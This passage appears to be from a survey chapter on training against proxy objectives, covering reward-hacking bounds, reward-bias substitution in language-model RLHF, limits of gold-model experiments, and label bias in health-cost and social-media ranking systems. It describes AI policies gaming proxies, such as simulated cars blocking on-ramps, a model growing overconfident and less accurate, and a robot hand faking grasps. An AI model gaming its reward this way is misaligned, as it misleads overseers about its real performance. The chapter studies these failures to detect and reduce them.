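Other work studies how far a policy can move before a proxy becomes unreliable. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r over the behaviour of a base policy. In their example, a traffic simulator uses average speed as a proxy for short journeys, and the two are correlated under normal human driving. But a policy trained to maximise average speed makes the automated cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

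Even so, correlation gives a lower bound on the true reward. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and write the true reward as

rP + √(1 − r²)W,

where P is the proxy and W is everything the proxy misses, scaled to a variance of 1 and uncorrelated with P. If a new policy raises the average of P by g, the true reward changes by rg plus √(1 − r²) times the change in W. The χ² divergence, which is the variance under the base policy of the ratio between new and old probabilities, limits how much any average can change. The gain in P accounts for g² of it, which leaves at most √(χ² − g²) for W. In the worst case, the whole of this works against the user:

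true gain ≥ rg − √(1 − r²)√(χ² − g²).

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derived this bound by finding the worst true reward with the given correlation, and they trained policies to maximise the bound. The earlier bound by Laidlaw and colleagues, [g − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r, is never higher.

Best-of-n has a χ² divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). For a single prompt with normally distributed proxy scores, the bound of Liu, Sun and Zheng gives the guarantees below, in standard deviations of the true reward. The last column shows the gain under the normal noise model for comparison.

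| n | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.6 | True gain with normal noise, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.78 | −0.18 | 0.92 |
| 100 | −0.60 | −3.74 | 1.50 |

A negative figure means the bound no longer rules out harm. At r = 0.6 this happens by n = 10, although best-of-10 may still work well.

The bounds assume that someone knows r, which requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour. They also assume that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does, since a correlation gives no information about unseen behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty strength, which a developer could not do in practice. Liu, Sun and Zheng chose r by its effect on the worst case, and acknowledge that there is no principled method for choosing it.

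In the language-model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, a χ² penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.94, and the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The difference between the two penalties is small, since results with the KL penalty varied by 0.27 between runs. Both penalties prevented the true reward from collapsing to 9.16. This result differs from Gao and colleagues' finding only in emphasis, because stopping training early would also have prevented the collapse.

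### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers often correct for a known flaw in a reward model, such as a preference for long answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that optimisation can then exploit a different flaw. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a published reward model and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. The table gives averages over four runs.

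| Measure | Without penalty | With strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty had its intended effect, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. But the model became more confident and less accurate on open questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

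Removing one bias from a reward model can expose another, as a small calculation shows. Suppose length and stated confidence both vary normally with variance 1 under the initial policy, with a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers hedge more. The reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confidence. With a KL penalty of weight 1, training shifts each feature's mean by its covariance with the reward. Length rises by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and confidence by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the developer removes the length term, training instead lowers length by 0.25 and raises confidence by 0.5. The reward model was already biased towards confidence, but its bias towards length had cancelled the effect.

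Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses would not reveal this. Its weight on length is now zero and its weight on confidence is unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. The outcome also depends on the policy that training starts from, and they construct four initial policies for which the same correction has identical test scores but four different results.

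The remedy is to optimise against the corrected reward, with best-of-n or a short training run, and then measure both quality and features that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues suggest measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough of these measurements to rule out a substitution.

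Accuracy on fixed comparisons can also mislead a developer who is choosing between reward models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on stories written by people. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with judges that answered immediately reached higher peak ratings from the gold judge. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the comparison does not show that reasoning caused the lower ratings. But for one reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2 percent accuracy produced a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3 percent.

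### What a gold model cannot show about people

Gold-model experiments measure how far a proxy departs from another model. Gao and colleagues point out that these experiments don't measure a second gap, between the labels and what people want. The gold model is itself a learned proxy for human judgements, and optimisation can exploit its errors too. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit their "true" reward model, so they did not train a policy directly on it.

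An example from Gao and colleagues shows the problem. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, which makes it the better answer by the experiment's standard.

A proxy and a gold model may also share errors, especially if they come from the same family of models. Optimisation that exploits a shared error raises both scores, so it looks like an improvement in the experiment. Raychev and colleagues looked for signs of this by using a different, larger model to compare stories from their two kinds of policy. It chose the policy with the higher gold rating in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line.

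The gold model of Gao and colleagues also labelled every pair without noise, whereas people disagree and make mistakes. Random mistakes average out as comparisons accumulate, but systematic ones do not. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. People preferred those attempts because they could not tell them from real grasps, and more comparisons from the same viewpoint would have reinforced the error.

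## Training on a recorded stand-in: health costs and viewing behaviour

Reward models learn from judgements that people make in order to train them. Many other systems learn from outcomes that an organisation already records for other reasons, such as a patient's bills or the time a user spends on a video. If the recorded label is not the outcome that matters, training can produce the wrong model even with the right loss function and a random sample of examples.

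### The part of the risk that held-out data miss

Let y be the outcome that matters and z the recorded stand-in. The true risk of a model f is

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), z)] + E[ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(f(x), z)].

The first term is the proxy risk, which training reduces. The second is the expected difference in loss between the two labels. Held-out examples also have the label z, so the loss on them estimates only the first term.

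Under squared error, the second term equals

E[y² − z²] + 2E[f(x)(z − y)],

and only the part containing f(x) can affect which model is best. Let d(x) be the average label error z − y at input x. If the model class contains every function, training on z returns the correct prediction plus d(x), and the objective bias is the average of d(x)². Label errors that average zero at every input therefore cause no objective bias. An error of the same size for everyone shifts all predictions equally, which does not matter to a programme that only needs to rank people. The ranking changes when the error varies with the inputs.

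Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per illness on patients in one group and $1,500 on patients in another, and a model predicts this spending perfectly. A programme that admits everyone with predicted spending of at least $6,000 will take patients with at least three illnesses from the first group but at least four from the second. The model's held-out error is still zero, because it is measured against spending. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, describe this kind of bias as harder to detect than others.

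### Health costs as a measure of need

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need the help most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used algorithm. It predicts a patient's total medical spending for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, using data such as diagnoses, medications and costs but not race.

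Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital's health system automatically identified for enrolment patients with scores above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The table compares patients with similar scores.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
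| Average cost in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was about equally accurate for Black and White patients as a measure of cost, but not as a measure of illness. Black patients at the enrolment threshold had 26 percent more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, as well as higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a measure.

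To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th-percentile threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A better algorithm would probably not reach 46.5 percent, because the swaps used illnesses recorded during the year that the score was meant to predict and never brought in sicker White patients from below the threshold.

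The bias arose because spending measures the care people receive, which depends on access as well as need. On average, Black patients had 58 percent more active chronic conditions than White patients but only 12 percent higher costs. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients had costs $1,801 lower per year. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

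Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients can still lack transport, child care or time off work. Black patients' distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of them may also reduce the care they receive. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Those with Black doctors took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

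### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way on different labels: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic conditions. The table covers patients the models had not trained on and shows what share of each outcome came from the 3 percent with the highest scores.

| Training label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
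|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it had trained on. Predictive accuracy therefore cannot be used to choose the label, because the choice depends on whether the programme is meant to reduce spending or treat illness. Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group but changed the other outcomes much less. Obermeyer and colleagues call the difference label choice bias.

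Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. The patients they enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With the inputs and training process unchanged, replacing the cost label with an index of health and cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

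### Later work on the same data

Leaving race out of the inputs does not remove a bias in the label. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) gives a formula for a simplified case in which the label overrates men's applications relative to women's. An applicant is more likely to be a man if the application has male-presenting features than if it has female-presenting ones. The label adds a bias to the model equal to this difference in probability multiplied by the men's advantage. If the advantage is 1 point and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the added bias is 0.6 points. This is on top of any bias the model would have if trained on the correct label.

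Removing other inputs can help, however. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, calculate what happens when a model trained on a proxy label gains an extra input. If g is the new prediction and x stands for the inputs it already had, the expected squared error on the true outcome y changes by

E[Var(g | x)] − 2E[Cov(g, y | x)].

The extra input does harm if the covariance is less than half the variance. This can happen when the label is wrong, but a correct label makes the two equal, so the input can only help.

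Their example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Adding the neighbourhood to the model correctly raises that person's predicted number of future arrests but moves the prediction further from the number of offences they are likely to commit.

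The same thing happens with health costs. Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic version of their data, which imitates the statistical patterns of the original without exposing real patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models on it to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one that left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

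In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the synthetic data to find out for which patients the commercial score is inaccurate. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, then grouped patients by the characteristics that predict illness. Across all patients, the average prediction was 1.35 conditions, almost exactly the actual average of 1.36. But the prediction was 0.78 too low for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which made up a third of the records, and 0.19 to 0.72 too high for the four healthier groups.

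The score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. Part of this gap arose because 49 percent of Black patients' records were in the underestimated group, compared with 33 percent of White patients'. But that group also had an internal gap of 0.61, which recalibrating the score for the whole group would not have removed. A model trained on conditions had an overall gap of only 0.13. Modenesi and colleagues also found that a model trained on cost overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a bias that a check on race alone would miss. These figures describe the synthetic data and may differ for the original patients.

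Comparing labels may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three outcomes from a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, or 3 percent of the data.

### Engagement as a measure of preference

Social media platforms commonly rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. Engagement labels are plentiful, but people also engage with posts they would rather not see.

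Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

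| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement was a weak guide to what users said they wanted. Twitter's engagement-based algorithm matched their stated preferences slightly better than chronological order did across all tweets, but worse for political ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the platform longer, so a test scored on engagement would have favoured it in both cases.

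The chronological baseline may be far from the best ranking, so these differences do not measure objective bias. Milli and colleagues came closer to measuring it by re-ranking each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's own answers and keeping the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. This benchmark is optimistic because it used actual answers, which a working system would have to predict. It was also limited to tweets already in the other two feeds.

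Two randomised experiments have since measured effects on real feeds. Kellogg Insight describes one that assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Northwestern University (2026) reports that, compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. The university also reports that a third feed, which reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters, cut exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

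The other experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), found that switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed on X (formerly Twitter) for seven weeks increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. An engagement label does not record changes in opinion, so a platform that checks only engagement would not notice them.

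### Weighting conflicting signals by uncertainty

Short-video platforms combine several behavioural signals, such as clicks, watch time and likes, and these often disagree. Shao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, split the true risk into proxy risk and label bias, as in the equation at the start of this section. Their labels compare two videos. Let y be 1 if the user would be more satisfied with the first video and 0 otherwise, let ȳ be the share of signals that favour the first, and let P be the model's probability that the first is better. Under cross-entropy, the difference in loss for the pair is

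(y − ȳ) ln[(1 − P)/P].

Suppose P is 0.8 and five of eight signals favour the first video, but the user would prefer the second. The proxy then understates the loss by 0.625 × 1.39 = 0.87.

Satisfaction is unobserved, so Shao and colleagues use disagreement between the signals as a clue to the size of the bias. Their model gives each video a score and a variance, and training raises the variance of videos that the signals rank very differently. Pairs of videos with high total variance then get more weight in the loss.

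Disagreement is a good clue only if the signals are usually right when they agree. ȳ differs from y by 0.5 when the signals split evenly, whatever the user prefers, and by 0 or 1 when they all agree. A misleading title might attract clicks, long views and comments, so that all eight signals favour a video the user regrets watching. In the example, the understatement would then be 1.39, the largest possible, but the pair would get little weight because the signals agree.

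The weights also leave the labels unchanged, so for any fixed positive weight, the loss on a pair is still lowest at P = ȳ. As with importance weights in active learning, the weights can therefore help only if the model is too limited to fit every pair separately.

In a seven-day test on a large platform, the method raised long views by 1.1 to 1.6 percent and likes by 0.9 to 1.3 percent, depending on the ranking system it modified. Seven-day retention rose by at most 0.015 percent. These are behavioural signals too, so they cannot show that satisfaction improved. Users' questionnaire answers are better evidence. Measured against those answers, the hit rate for the top-ranked video rose from 48.5 to 53.1 percent. Across 3 million samples, the model's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the mismatch between behavioural and questionnaire rankings. But the hit rates come from a system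 that already trained on questionnaire answers, so they do not show that the method works without such answers.

### Auditing one proxy with another

The second measure in each of these audits is also a proxy. For example, a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer recorded diagnoses. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis among the sources of biased medical labels and calls measurement bias inevitable. Measurement bias can affect even device readings. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, differ in accuracy between racial groups.

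Stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to what is good for people or for others. In the study by Milli and colleagues, ranking by stated preference reduced hostility mainly by removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Whether that feed is better depends on the goal, which is why the first step in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, is to define the problem the algorithm is meant to solve.

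An audit against an imperfect measure can still be informative if the direction of the measure's error is known. At the enrolment threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 recorded conditions and White patients 3.8. If the records included 80 percent of Black patients' conditions and 90 percent of White patients', the true averages would be 6.0 and 4.2, a gap of 1.8 instead of 1.0. If the records omitted none of Black patients' conditions, they would have to omit about 21 percent of White patients' for the true averages to be equal. Since the evidence on access suggests that the records omit a larger share of Black patients' conditions, the measured gap is more likely to be too small than too large.

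The second measure should also have different sources of error from the training label. A model trained on recorded diagnoses will look good in an audit that uses recorded diagnoses, even if both miss the same patients. Blood tests are a better check, although they cover only the patients who had them.

If the true outcome is expensive to measure, an auditor can measure it for a random subset and estimate the missing term of the risk directly. If the difference in loss between the two labels has a standard deviation of 0.3, a subset of 1,000 cases gives the average difference with a standard error of about 0.01. The subset has to be random because users who volunteer for a satisfaction survey may differ from those who ignore it.

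*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives true criminal behaviour as an example of an outcome that is impossible to observe. It recommends testing whether a conclusion holds under different plausible assumptions about how the proxy relates to the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did this with 25,918 felony arrest cases, simulating offences under a range of assumptions. Leaving the neighbourhood out of the model improved predictions of crime if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and arrest record, but worsened predictions if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.
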